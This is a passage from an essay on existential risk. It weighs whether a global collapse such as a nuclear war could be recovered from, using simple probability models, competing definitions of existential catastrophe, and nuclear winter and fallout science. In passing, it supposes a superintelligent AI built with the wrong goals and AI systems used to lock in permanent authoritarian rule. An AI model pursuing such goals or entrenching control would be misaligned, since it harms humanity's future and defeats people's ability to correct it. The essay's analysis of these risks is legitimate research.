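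Past collapses are a poor guide at either level because they were local. Ord noted that when the Roman Empire collapsed, many of its people survived, its eastern half continued, and China and the Americas were unaffected. According to A Happier World, the city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years later. By then it had industrial neighbours and had long been part of a wider recovery. The survivors of a global collapse would have no such neighbours to trade with or copy.

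### What has to come back, and by when

Recovery can mean returning to the level from which civilization fell, or going well beyond it. For Bostrom, it means reaching technological maturity, so a society that rebuilt the technology of 1950 and never went further would still be a case of permanent stagnation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues instead that recovery does not have to reproduce today's institutions or technologies, as long as people can restore enough capacity for a "viable human future". This avoids treating the loss of particular states or industries as permanent damage to humanity. But readers could disagree about whether a stable world of subsistence farmers is viable, so the test still requires a judgment about what humanity needs.

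The usual time limit for recovery is extremely long. Bostrom wrote that a delay of even several million years would be "brief" compared with the time a mature civilization would have to use the resources of space. Someone who cares only about life on Earth would still have the billion years that Parfit expected the planet to remain habitable.

By comparison, estimates of recovery times are short. Jehn put the whole journey from foraging to a modern industrial society at about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He added up three stages:

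- Foraging to established farming takes around 2,000 years, based mainly on archaeological evidence from the Near East. It might take only 500 if the setback was incomplete.
- Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society takes around 2,500 years, based on a study of 23 regional histories.
- Pre-industrial society to modern industry takes around 500 years, based on the falling share of workers employed in agriculture.

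These are estimates of how long recovery takes under favourable conditions, not of how likely it is. Jehn assembled them from different societies because no single society went through all three stages in this way. Societies that never completed a stage cannot provide a duration for it. Jehn concluded that people would probably get back to pre-industrial levels in a few thousand years if the collapse had not wrecked the planet, but that a return to industry was quite uncertain.

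A recovery that takes 5,000 years would be an immense loss for the people living through it, but in a risk budget the delay matters mainly because something else could kill the survivors before they recover.

### Ord's test

Ord counts a collapse as unrecoverable, and so as an existential catastrophe, if the survivors are more likely to go extinct than to rebuild civilization. He does not require them to remain without civilization until the end of time. Such a collapse is the decisive event in human history, even if the last people die many thousands of years later.

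A simple model makes the test more precise. Suppose that in each century after the collapse, survivors have a constant chance r of rebuilding and a constant chance e of going extinct. If neither happens, the next century begins with the same odds. The chance that they eventually recover, P, must then satisfy:

P = r + (1 − r − e) × P

which gives:

P(recovery) = r / (r + e)

By Ord's test, the collapse is existential whenever e is greater than r. If both are very small, the survivors may wait a long time, but the outcome depends only on the ratio of e to r.

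Ord's estimate of natural extinction risk is a starting value for e. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and he puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.01%. His other interviewer, Arden Koehler, suggested that the risk should fall back to about this level once civilization was gone. Ord thought this was roughly right but said it would depend on the cause of the collapse. Extreme global warming, for example, could leave the survivors in a very different world from their ancestors'.

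| Chance of rebuilding per century (r) | Chance of extinction per century (e) | Chance of eventual recovery | Average wait until one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 9,900 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 5,000 years |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% | 91,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 9,100 years |

An r of 1% is fairly cautious, since recovery would then take 10,000 years on average, twice Jehn's estimate. Even so, survivors who face only natural risks almost always recover. If their extinction risk is a hundred times higher, their chance of recovery falls to 50%, exactly on the boundary of Ord's test.

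In the same interview, Ord said that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9%, while others put it at 10%. He added that there was very little information to settle the question, and he took no position on it in *The Precipice*. In the model, with e at 0.01%, a 99.9% chance of recovery requires r to be about 10%, which means rebuilding takes about a thousand years on average. A 10% chance requires r to be about 0.001%, or one recovery every nine million years, which is far longer than humans have existed. A pessimist therefore has to argue that survivors would face much more than the natural risk of extinction, or that something might prevent recovery altogether.

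The model handles the second possibility badly because it treats r as a known number. Suppose there is a 50% chance that r is 2% and a 50% chance that rebuilding is impossible. The average value of r is then 1%, and using that average in the model gives a 99% chance of recovery at the natural extinction rate. The true chance is just under 50%, because more time does not help if rebuilding is impossible. Much of the disagreement about recovery is probably about whether rebuilding is possible, more than how long it would take. One example is the dispute over whether industry could restart without easily mined coal.

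The two rates would also change over time. Rebuilding might be easiest in the first decades, while people still remember how machines work and can salvage parts, or it might have to wait until the population has grown. Extinction is most likely soon after the disaster, when the surviving groups are smallest. If survivors have a 10% chance of dying out before the constant rates apply, the 99% in the table falls to 89%. Researchers have studied that early period more directly than any other part of the problem.

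### How many survivors are enough

Rodriguez examined three disasters of increasing severity and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Example | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | A pandemic that leaves infrastructure and climate intact | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | A nuclear war with severe infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
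| 99.99% | 800,000 | A war with nuclear and biological weapons, extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even before allowing for ruined infrastructure or a changed climate. This is far above the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, which she put at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A group below that minimum would not necessarily die out.

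Part of her argument is that survivors would have a "grace period", when they could live on leftover food, fuel, tools and medicines while learning to farm, fish or hunt. In the first two disasters, billions or hundreds of millions of people would compete for these supplies, and she expected many of them to die in the violence and famine that followed. She estimated that the supplies would last the remaining survivors from about a year to more than a decade. Many people would already know how to farm, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers today. In the nuclear case, she expected severe cooling to last at most ten years and farming to remain possible in some less affected places, such as New Zealand.

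The rest of Rodriguez's case is that survivors would be scattered. If n groups each have a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is qⁿ. Rodriguez applied this to 8 million survivors and a very pessimistic q of 99%. If the survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% for eight groups of a million. But a 99% chance of dying out is much harder to believe for a group of a million than for a small band, because only a few hundred of the million would have to survive.

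This calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledged. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. She gave the example of survivors confined to one small habitable region, where a single drought, epidemic or attack might reach them all.

A lasting failure of farming would also affect every group at once, so being scattered would offer little protection. Rodriguez assumed that people could return to ordinary agriculture within about a decade. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a disaster in which they cannot. A society that kept its industry might produce food in other ways, such as growing microbes. According to the study, small groups living after a collapse would be much less likely to endure, because they would struggle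 to make the equipment, keep the power on and obtain minerals such as cobalt.

Rodriguez described her work as a first step. She based it on interviews with experts, published research and rough calculations, and spent from under an hour to ten hours on each part. It gives good reason to doubt that a disaster with hundreds of millions of survivors would lead quickly to extinction, because her estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for that to be likely. It is less reassuring about disasters with tens of thousands of survivors. It also covers only about the first generation after a disaster, so it doesn't show whether survivors who can feed themselves would go on to rebuild civilization.

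The researcher Haydn Belfield discussed this later stage in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on the post by A Happier World, he summarized his view that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a rebuilt world.

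### Why rebuilding might fail

Bostrom demands an explanation of why recovery would fail, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that evidence of an AI-caused disaster's severity is not evidence that its effects would be permanent, which requires a separate argument. The most commonly proposed obstacles to recovery are used-up fuels and ores, a damaged climate and lost knowledge.

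One worry is that survivors would struggle to industrialize again because much of the easily reached coal that powered the first industrial societies is gone. A Happier World argues that the 80 million people left after a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would have an "incredibly hard time" industrializing without accessible coal. It still expects them to succeed, partly because they could salvage and copy surviving machines. Jehn adds that people have also mined the metals that were easiest to reach. This is less worrying than the loss of coal, which can't be reused once burned, because much of the mined metal is now in buildings, vehicles and scrapyards, already refined. Survivors could smelt iron with charcoal and drive machines with water or wind, but producing charcoal takes up land that they may need for food.

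If scarce fuel only slows recovery, it makes little difference under natural extinction risk. Cutting r from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of eventual recovery from 99% to 91%. If e is 1%, the same cut lowers it from 50% to 9%. Scarce fuel would also matter more if it affected whether growth can start at all. Without cheap energy, output might never grow faster than the population, and a farming society could stay poor indefinitely. Nobody has tested this, because every country that has industrialized had access to fossil fuels, either its own or imported.

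Climate damage matters most if the collapse ends farming, since people have only ever developed farming in the relatively stable climate of roughly the last 12,000 years. The cooling from a nuclear winter would pass within years, but warming from carbon dioxide could last for many thousands of years. Ord looked at climate models with up to about 20°C of warming and found that substantial parts of the Earth would still be habitable. He compared this with finding a planet with only a third of the Earth's land, which nobody would think too small for a civilization. This is a good reply to the worry that survivors would run out of space, but a weaker one to the worry that harvests would be too unreliable to support towns, because farming could still fail often in habitable places.

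Knowledge is easy to lose when the people who hold it die. Rodriguez described the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 men died after becoming stranded in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for generations. The explorers lacked the hunting techniques they needed. But she found almost all the facts that would have saved them and other lost expeditions, or close substitutes, in a popular survival manual. Survivors of a collapse would also have libraries full of more advanced knowledge.

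Much of industry relies on skills that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions alone. Medieval Europeans, for example, lived among Roman concrete buildings but could make little concrete themselves. But Jehn points out that earlier societies often had the means to make an invention and lacked only the idea. Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did. People after a collapse would know that engines, vaccines and electric lights are possible, and would have broken examples to study. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed, which suggests how much outside help can matter. Jehn did not expect survivors to have this advantage, because no industrial countries would be left to learn from, but books and ruins might provide part of it.

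Wiblin raised a different obstacle in his interview with Ord. If a damaged planet could feed only a billion people, there might never be enough specialists and factories to make something as complex as a microprocessor. Ord replied that the world had already industrialized to some extent by the time it had a billion people. He expected a population held at that size to go further, given enough time and knowledge of how later technologies worked. He agreed that some populations would be too small, since ten people could not run a modern economy. The obstacle therefore matters only if a plausible disaster could keep the population that small permanently, and a population with enough land and food would normally grow.

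Bostrom suggested two other mechanisms. One is an irreversible decline in the human gene pool. The other is a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and that people can never erase from memory. If using the discovery requires advanced industry, a society that has lost its industry cannot use it and can begin to rebuild. The danger returns only once people regain the necessary technology, so this mechanism explains repeated collapse better than permanent collapse.

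### Collapses that keep happening

Bostrom argued that cycles of collapse and recovery are unlikely to go on forever, and a rough calculation illustrates why. Even if each cycle has a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance that the pattern lasts for ten cycles is 35%, and for fifty cycles about 0.5%. Bostrom also thought the recurrent-collapse hypothesis fits awkwardly with the fact that people today live in the first technological civilization on Earth. If long series of cycles with similar populations were common, most people would live in later civilizations.

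The odds of recovery may change from one collapse to the next. Each civilization might make the next recovery harder by using up more fuel and ore, or easier by leaving behind more knowledge. If recovery kept getting harder, a series of recoverable collapses would end in an unrecoverable one, even if none was severe enough to prevent recovery on its own.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates repeated collapses in ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilization draws down a stock of resources each year and collapses when the stock runs out or an outside shock hits. It then lies dormant for a set period before regaining a fraction of its original resources. Some of the futures never collapse. One that does, "Living with the Land", uses up its initial resources in 240 years and then repeats a cycle of 100 dormant years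 and 24 active ones. It is active for about 38% of the 1,000 years, the lowest share in the study.

Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of resource use and the fraction of resources regained after a collapse had the largest effects on these results. They concluded that using fewer resources may do at least as much to avoid collapse as reducing outside hazards. But they chose most of the values to fit descriptions of imagined societies rather than taking them from historical data, and they set the yearly chance of an outside shock to zero in half of the futures. The simulation also cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent, because recovery always follows the set delay. Each recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock, so the restored amount never shrinks from one cycle to the next.

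A small extension of the earlier model shows why the possibility of further collapses still matters. Suppose survivors recover from any collapse with probability p, and each rebuilt civilization has a chance s of reaching lasting safety. Otherwise it collapses again. The chance of eventually reaching safety is:

P(safety) = p × s / (1 − p × (1 − s))

If p is 99% and s is only 10%, humanity still has a 91% chance of eventually becoming safe, because people usually get many more attempts. If s stays at 10% but p is 50%, which puts a single collapse on the boundary of Ord's test, the chance falls to 9%.

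## How to count a collapse that may or may not be permanent

People alive when a civilization collapses can only estimate the odds that it will recover. After a nuclear war, for example, the survivors might rebuild within 5,000 years or die out after 10,000. An outcome-based definition classifies the collapse by what finally happens, while an expected-value definition classifies it by how much it lowers the expected value of the future when it occurs, which depends on the odds of recovery at that time.

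### Judging a collapse by its outcome

Greaves considers an outcome-based definition in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She takes that value to be the amount that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. By this standard, whether a war was an existential catastrophe from the start depends on whether its survivors eventually rebuild everything or die out, even if that takes thousands of years and whatever the survivors expected in the meantime.

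An author can use this definition in a risk budget, because estimating the chance of an outcome doesn't require knowing whether it will happen. Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war is one such estimate.

The definition becomes awkward when a long chain of causes separates the event from the loss. Greaves imagines helping someone across a road, where the small delay changes which people are later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Helping the person would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but mostly harmless, since nobody could have foreseen it and not helping was just as likely to end badly.

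She considers counting only the harm in the event itself, but this would exclude the standard examples, because most of the loss from an extinction or a collapse comes in the ages afterward. Another fix is to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but she thinks it may then be more natural to define the catastrophe by expected value.

Collapse raises the same problem in a less exotic form. Suppose the survivors of a war rebuild farms and towns, but an epidemic kills all their descendants 3,000 years later. The war left the population small and exposed, but the outcome alone does not show how much of the loss to attribute to the war.

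### Judging it by the expected loss

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) used two imagined regimes to argue for an expected-value definition of existential catastrophe. In one, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano stops farming for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counted, the eruption would be the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage came when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's definition also counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

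In the other example, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime, so it is unclear under Bostrom's definition whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say that it isn't, because people have the same kind of reason to prevent it. But if humanity escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

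Suppose the regime leaves a 5% chance of escape and full recovery. The takeover removes 95% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. If the regime later makes escape impossible, that is another existential catastrophe, because it removes the remaining expected value. If people escape instead, the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe, but expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this rise an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale.

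Greaves makes the definition more exact by adding a threshold. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given immediate extinction)]

where V is the value of the future, E is its expected value, and α is the "large fraction". She suggests 90% for α but says 50% would also be reasonable. She does not mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

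If recovery restores everything, a collapse with a chance p of recovery reduces the expected value by a fraction 1 − p. With α at 50%, the collapse is an existential catastrophe if recovery is less likely than not, the same boundary Ord uses in his test. With α at 90%, it is one only if the chance of recovery is below 10%.

Greaves's test case is a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global regime that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. The regime's takeover destroys about 99% of the expected value, so it passes either threshold. Under the outcome-based definition, one could say only that the takeover has about a 99% chance of being an existential catastrophe.

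An expected-value definition must also specify which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, so the verdict depends on who is judging and when. This creates a puzzle in a case she calls "secret lock-in", where a dictatorship has AI technology that makes its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. If the public finds out years later, its estimate of the future's value falls sharply, although the discovery itself does no damage.

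Greaves avoids calling the discovery a catastrophe by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. Similarly, survivors of a war who learn three centuries later that they cannot restart industry would be finding out that they had already lost most of their future.

### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential" and argues that, once the term has a workable meaning, this definition amounts to the expected value approach rather than a third one.

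If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship that humanity has only a slim chance of escaping would hardly reduce it, because the best possible future would be almost as good as before. Under a literal reading of this definition, even extinction might not reduce potential, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle bring everyone back. The definition could be limited to realistic futures, but whether a future is realistic depends on its probability, and weighting futures by their probability leads to expected value.

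Potential could also be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this definition, since many existential catastrophes are bad precisely because people are not expected to act well. For example, a permanent dictatorship might do little harm if humanity were going to follow the best possible policy. That leaves ordinary expected value, which takes people's likely behaviour into account.

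Ord's explanation of his definition is consistent with this. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he includes collapses that leave "some remote chance of recovery". If the definition required permanence to be certain, no real collapse could meet it while anyone was still alive.

### Nuclear war under the two definitions

If a full-scale nuclear war has a 2% chance of a terminal outcome, as Ord estimated, and the survivors otherwise recover completely, the war destroys 2% of the expected value of the future. This is below a 50% threshold, so the war itself is not an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition.

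The risk budget should still include the 2% of such wars after which the survivors die out or lose any realistic prospect of rebuilding. The later event that causes this outcome is an existential catastrophe even if the war itself was not, and preventing the war would prevent that event too. With Ord's 5% chance of war, the entry is therefore 0.1% (5% × 2%) under either definition.

The two definitions give different totals if an author applies the threshold to a war and then counts the war's full probability. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of happening, and the collapse it would cause has a 60% chance of being permanent. Counting permanent outcomes gives 3%. Counting every event that passes a 50% threshold gives 5%, although humanity would recover in two-fifths of those cases. Counting events can also include the same loss twice, for example if a regime's takeover and its later closing of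 the last escape are listed separately. A threshold is useful for deciding what to call an event, but a budget should add up either the chances of terminal outcomes or the expected losses.

These two sums agree only if every future has either full value or none. Convergence Analysis puts events that destroy part of humanity's potential, but not the vast majority of it, in a separate class called "non-existential trajectory changes". An estimate that counts only terminal outcomes gives these changes no weight.

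Suppose that the survivors rebuild in the other 98% of cases, but that the rebuilt world's future is worth only 90% as much as the future without the war. The 90% is an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The expected loss from the war is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118, or 11.8%

With a 5% chance of war, the entry rises from 0.1% to 0.59%, which is 5% of 11.8%. Worlds that a standard risk budget treats as full recoveries account for 9.8 of those 11.8 percentage points.

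| Value of the future after recovery, relative to no war | Expected loss if the war happens | Entry with a 5% chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 98% | 4.0% | 0.20% |
| 95% | 6.9% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 0.59% |
| 80% | 21.6% | 1.08% |

A lasting loss of 2% in the recovered worlds would double the entry. But the war would pass Greaves's lower threshold only if recovered futures were worth no more than about half as much as the future without the war. If recovery instead led to a world 2% better than the one the war destroyed, the gain would roughly cancel Ord's estimate.

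The 0.59% is a share of the future's expected value, not the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is what Ord's 0.1% estimates. Comparing it with his 10% for AI would be misleading unless the AI figure were adjusted in the same way.

### Why a recovered world might be worse

The strongest argument for a figure below 100% is that survivors may regain their technology without regaining the values and institutions that made it beneficial. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead 2015) made this argument to explain why the funder Open Philanthropy worked on disasters that would leave survivors. Beckstead thought civilization was significantly more likely than not to recover fully from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people, but he saw some chance, which he called highly uncertain, that it never would.

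His argument rests partly on uncertainty about what caused the progress of the last few centuries, which included the spread of democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, greater equality for women and the growth of science. He knew of no earlier period with comparable progress, and historians disagree about why it happened. David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable for a species that could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Joel Mokyr thought industry had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, without which no country would have developed computers or antibiotics.

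There is also no useful precedent. By Beckstead's figures, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic each killed about 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress began and so could not have interrupted it. He compared humanity to an inexperienced person caring for a sapling, who might be fairly sure that it would survive losing 40% of its branches but could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood.

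Beckstead also described how the damage might happen. Innovative science is concentrated in a limited number of places and depends on skills that researchers teach their students in person, so a war that destroyed those places could stall progress for decades or longer. Open societies might lose ground to authoritarian ones, and a hostile culture might spread worldwide and become permanent. Countries might return to frequent war with weapons far more powerful than today's. He also worried that a violent, authoritarian world would be more likely to build a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals.

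*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, a set of notes by Michael Aird from 2020, raises a similar doubt. Ord had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not get through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Aird agreed that the country was unlikely to be a direct target or to lose its technology, but he could easily imagine its institutions getting worse. Perhaps more than a billion people might try to reach it, global trade might stop, and desperate governments might attack. More generally, he expected economies and technology to recover in many scenarios but was much less sure that morals and politics would, because he did not know how inevitable democracy or the end of slavery had been.

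Beckstead judged that the possible benefits of a disaster would not outweigh the harm, though he admitted that this judgment would be hard to justify formally. A disaster might serve as a warning, or a slower return to dangerous technologies might give people more time to prepare for them. People cite the 1918 pandemic when they argue for better defences against disease, for example, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He also thought most preparation for a technology such as advanced AI becomes easier as the technology gets closer, so a long delay would help less than it seems.

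Neither author justifies a particular percentage, and their reasons describe two different losses. If a rebuilt world is more likely to destroy itself, that later disaster is a terminal outcome, and a budget may already include it under another cause, such as AI or engineered pandemics. Adding it to the nuclear entry as well would count it twice. If the rebuilt world survives but is permanently less free or less kind, a budget of terminal outcomes does not include that loss.

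The damage might not last. If rebuilding takes 5,000 years, the values of the first survivors may have little influence on the civilization that emerges. Its values would then resemble those that societies tend to develop as they industrialize. The recovered future would be worse only if today's world is better than the typical outcome of industrialization, which is plausible on Mokyr's account of history but harder to defend on Christian's. After a shallower collapse, with recovery in decades, the war itself could have more influence on what followed.

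### The case against all-or-nothing scoring

Beckstead was concerned about partial losses at least as early as *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters most, but pointed out that this does not show that preventing existential catastrophes is the best way to protect it. Smaller changes to the course of history might also last, and might be easier to bring about.

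MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, have developed this into a broader case against Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome", which he called Maxipok. They split the effect of an action into a change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and a change in the value of the future if humanity avoids one. With P for that probability, K for that value, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the total change is

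(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

For the illustrative nuclear war, P falls from 1 to 0.98 and K from 1 to 0.9. The formula gives a loss of 0.02 through existential catastrophe and 0.098 through a worse future, for the same total of 11.8% as before. Of this loss, a risk budget includes only the 0.02.

The main example shows how ignoring the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs can lead to a bad decision. In this example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but would also lock in more authoritarian control, making civilization 5% less valuable at every future time. The expected value is 99% of a safe and free future without the government and 95% with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice because it lowers the chance of existential catastrophe.

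Maxipok would be right if almost all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and nothing people did could put them in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and they examine three reasons for believing it:

- Any reasonably good civilization might eventually converge on a near-best one. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
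- Value might have an upper limit that many futures would come close to. They reply that badness seems to have no matching lower limit, so terrible futures could still differ enormously from one another.
- The best uses of resources might be so much better than the others that only near-best futures matter. They are undecided about this, but reply that different groups could divide the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly. The total could then fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum.

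They add that uncertainty tends to count against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-peaked distribution of futures with a smoother one generally puts weight in the middle. The exception is if the best futures are much better in the two-peaked case, which they doubt anyone can establish.

For a recovered collapse, the convergence argument matters most. If every rebuilt civilization eventually reaches a near-best state, damage to its values makes almost no difference in the long run, and the nuclear entry stays close to 0.1%. The other two arguments give weaker reasons to discount that damage. Even if all futures are either excellent or nearly worthless, a war could make a rebuilt civilization more likely to end up nearly worthless. Ord's 2% would then be too low unless it already included that possibility.

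MacAskill and Assadi think values and institutions may soon become permanent, so they reject the view that the effects of anything short of extinction fade over enough time. AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking that their goals have not changed. Settlers in other star systems might hold their territory forever if interstellar distances make defence much easier than attack. MacAskill and Assadi consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. The lasting damage from a nuclear war would then depend heavily on the state of the recovered world when it reaches these technologies.

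How much this matters depends on how good the future is likely to be without a disaster. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives an example in which the chance of survival is 80% and the future, given survival, achieves only 10% of its possible value. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, since 0.8 × 12.5% equals 1 × 10%. MacAskill acknowledges that it is much less clear how to bring about such an improvement, and calls this the strongest argument against his view.

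Arepo (2022) objects to this vocabulary in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*. Arepo sees little reason for a firm line between recoverable and unrecoverable collapse, because each is a matter of probability, and on some pessimistic assumptions humanity's present situation might already count as unrecoverable. Recovery is also not the final goal for someone who cares most about whether civilization eventually spreads to other stars. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* builds on the idea that "recovery is not enough", since each civilization may use up the most accessible resources. If the present civilization has a 50% chance of lasting success and a rebuilt one has 45%, the rebuilt one's prospects are worth 90% as much, even if the two have identical technology and values.

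### The two-way division as a simplification

Bostrom replied to Beckstead's 2013 argument in an email that Beckstead published with it. He wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best", which would be true but useless. He also pointed out that existential risk already includes many changes of trajectory, since getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state counts as an existential catastrophe.

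He conceded, however, that the concept is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories" than if they vary continuously, in which case people would have to make a more complicated calculation. He thought extinction fitted the division well, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time.

This is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb. Arepo notes that Bostrom originally offered Maxipok as "at best" such a rule, so an example like the world government shows that it can fail, but not that another rule would do better. The expected-value alternative requires an estimate of how good a rebuilt civilization's whole future would be compared with that of one that never collapsed. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this, and two careful authors could easily differ by far more than the 2 percentage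 points enough to double the nuclear entry.

The simplification, which sets the term for a recovered world to zero, is much safer for extinction than for collapse. If everyone dies and leaves no successors, there is no recovered world to value. For a war with a 98% chance of recovery, that term is the most uncertain part of the estimate.

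## Why nuclear war and pandemics are scored mainly as collapse

Ord gives humanity's potential a 98% chance of surviving a full-scale nuclear war because he thinks some people would live through it and they or their descendants would rebuild. He has similar reasons for his low estimate for natural pandemics. The argument applies poorly to engineered pandemics, which make up more than 99% of the pandemic risk in his table.

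### The survivor argument

The argument has four premises, and at least one place has to satisfy all of them:

1. The direct harm misses the place, or leaves enough people alive there.
2. The people there can feed themselves.
3. The cause fades before it kills them, and does not pursue them.
4. They or their descendants rebuild civilization.

If no place satisfies the first three, everyone dies. If some places do but none of them also satisfies the fourth, the collapse is unrecoverable. If even one place satisfies all four, the disaster is at worst a recoverable collapse. Ord thinks nearly all full-scale nuclear wars would end this way, so his table excludes most of their probability.

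Extinction is hard to argue for because survival in one good place is enough to prevent it. But an estimate as low as 2% requires near certainty about each of the four premises. The chance that all four hold is the product of each one's chance given that the earlier ones hold. For that product to reach 98%, the four chances have to average about 99.5%. Ord did not calculate his figure this way, but a reader who gives any one premise only a 95% chance must put the chance of a terminal outcome at 5% or more, which raises the nuclear entry from 0.1% to at least 0.25%.

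### Where the bombs and fallout would land

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, sets out four scenarios for researchers to model. The largest is an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, and the others involve 400, 150 and one. The National Academies committee placed every detonation in the Northern Hemisphere and assumed that each country would fire half its weapons and keep the rest to defend itself against others. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles could supply.

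Little fallout would reach the far south. *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries* (Green, 2024) updates a government-funded 1987 study of New Zealand. The heaviest radioactive particles fall within two days, and lighter ones that stay in the lower atmosphere come down within weeks in the hemisphere where the bombs exploded. Only about 13% of fallout rises high enough to circle the globe, and about 2% of that would reach New Zealand. The study projected no detectable rise in cancer over 70 years. Even if three megatons of warheads exploded on Australia and nobody took precautions, it estimated that radioactive iodine would cause about 650 fatal cancers.

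These figures are old, and the National Academies' 2025 review cannot confirm them because Congress omitted fallout from its task. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for fallout to threaten New Zealand's survival. Ord also concluded that fallout from all the weapons in the Cold War arsenals at their peak could not have caused extinction.

### How nuclear winter works

A war in the north could still kill people in the south through nuclear winter, which Ord calls the main known mechanism for a terminal outcome. It has five steps:

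1. The heat of each explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires.
2. Where there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, where air mixes very little vertically, soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the black particles, and the warmed air lifts them higher.
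3. Winds spread the soot around the Northern Hemisphere within months. It takes about two years to reach its peak in the middle and high latitudes of the south.
4. Less sunlight reaches the ground. Land cools within weeks and the upper ocean over years, so the global average reaches its lowest point two to four years after the war.
5. Cold and reduced rainfall cut harvests.

Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a US defence research laboratory, says this basic mechanism is well understood and accepted, but that predictions of its severity still differ.

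The most widely studied case is 5 million tonnes of soot, which researchers often use to represent a regional war, such as one between India and Pakistan. The National Academies found that this amount lowers the global average temperature by about 1.4°C in the main climate models. In one simulation, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cools by 1.5–5°C in summer and 2–8°C in winter. Land in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere cools by 0.5–1.5°C, and coasts generally cool less than the interiors of continents.

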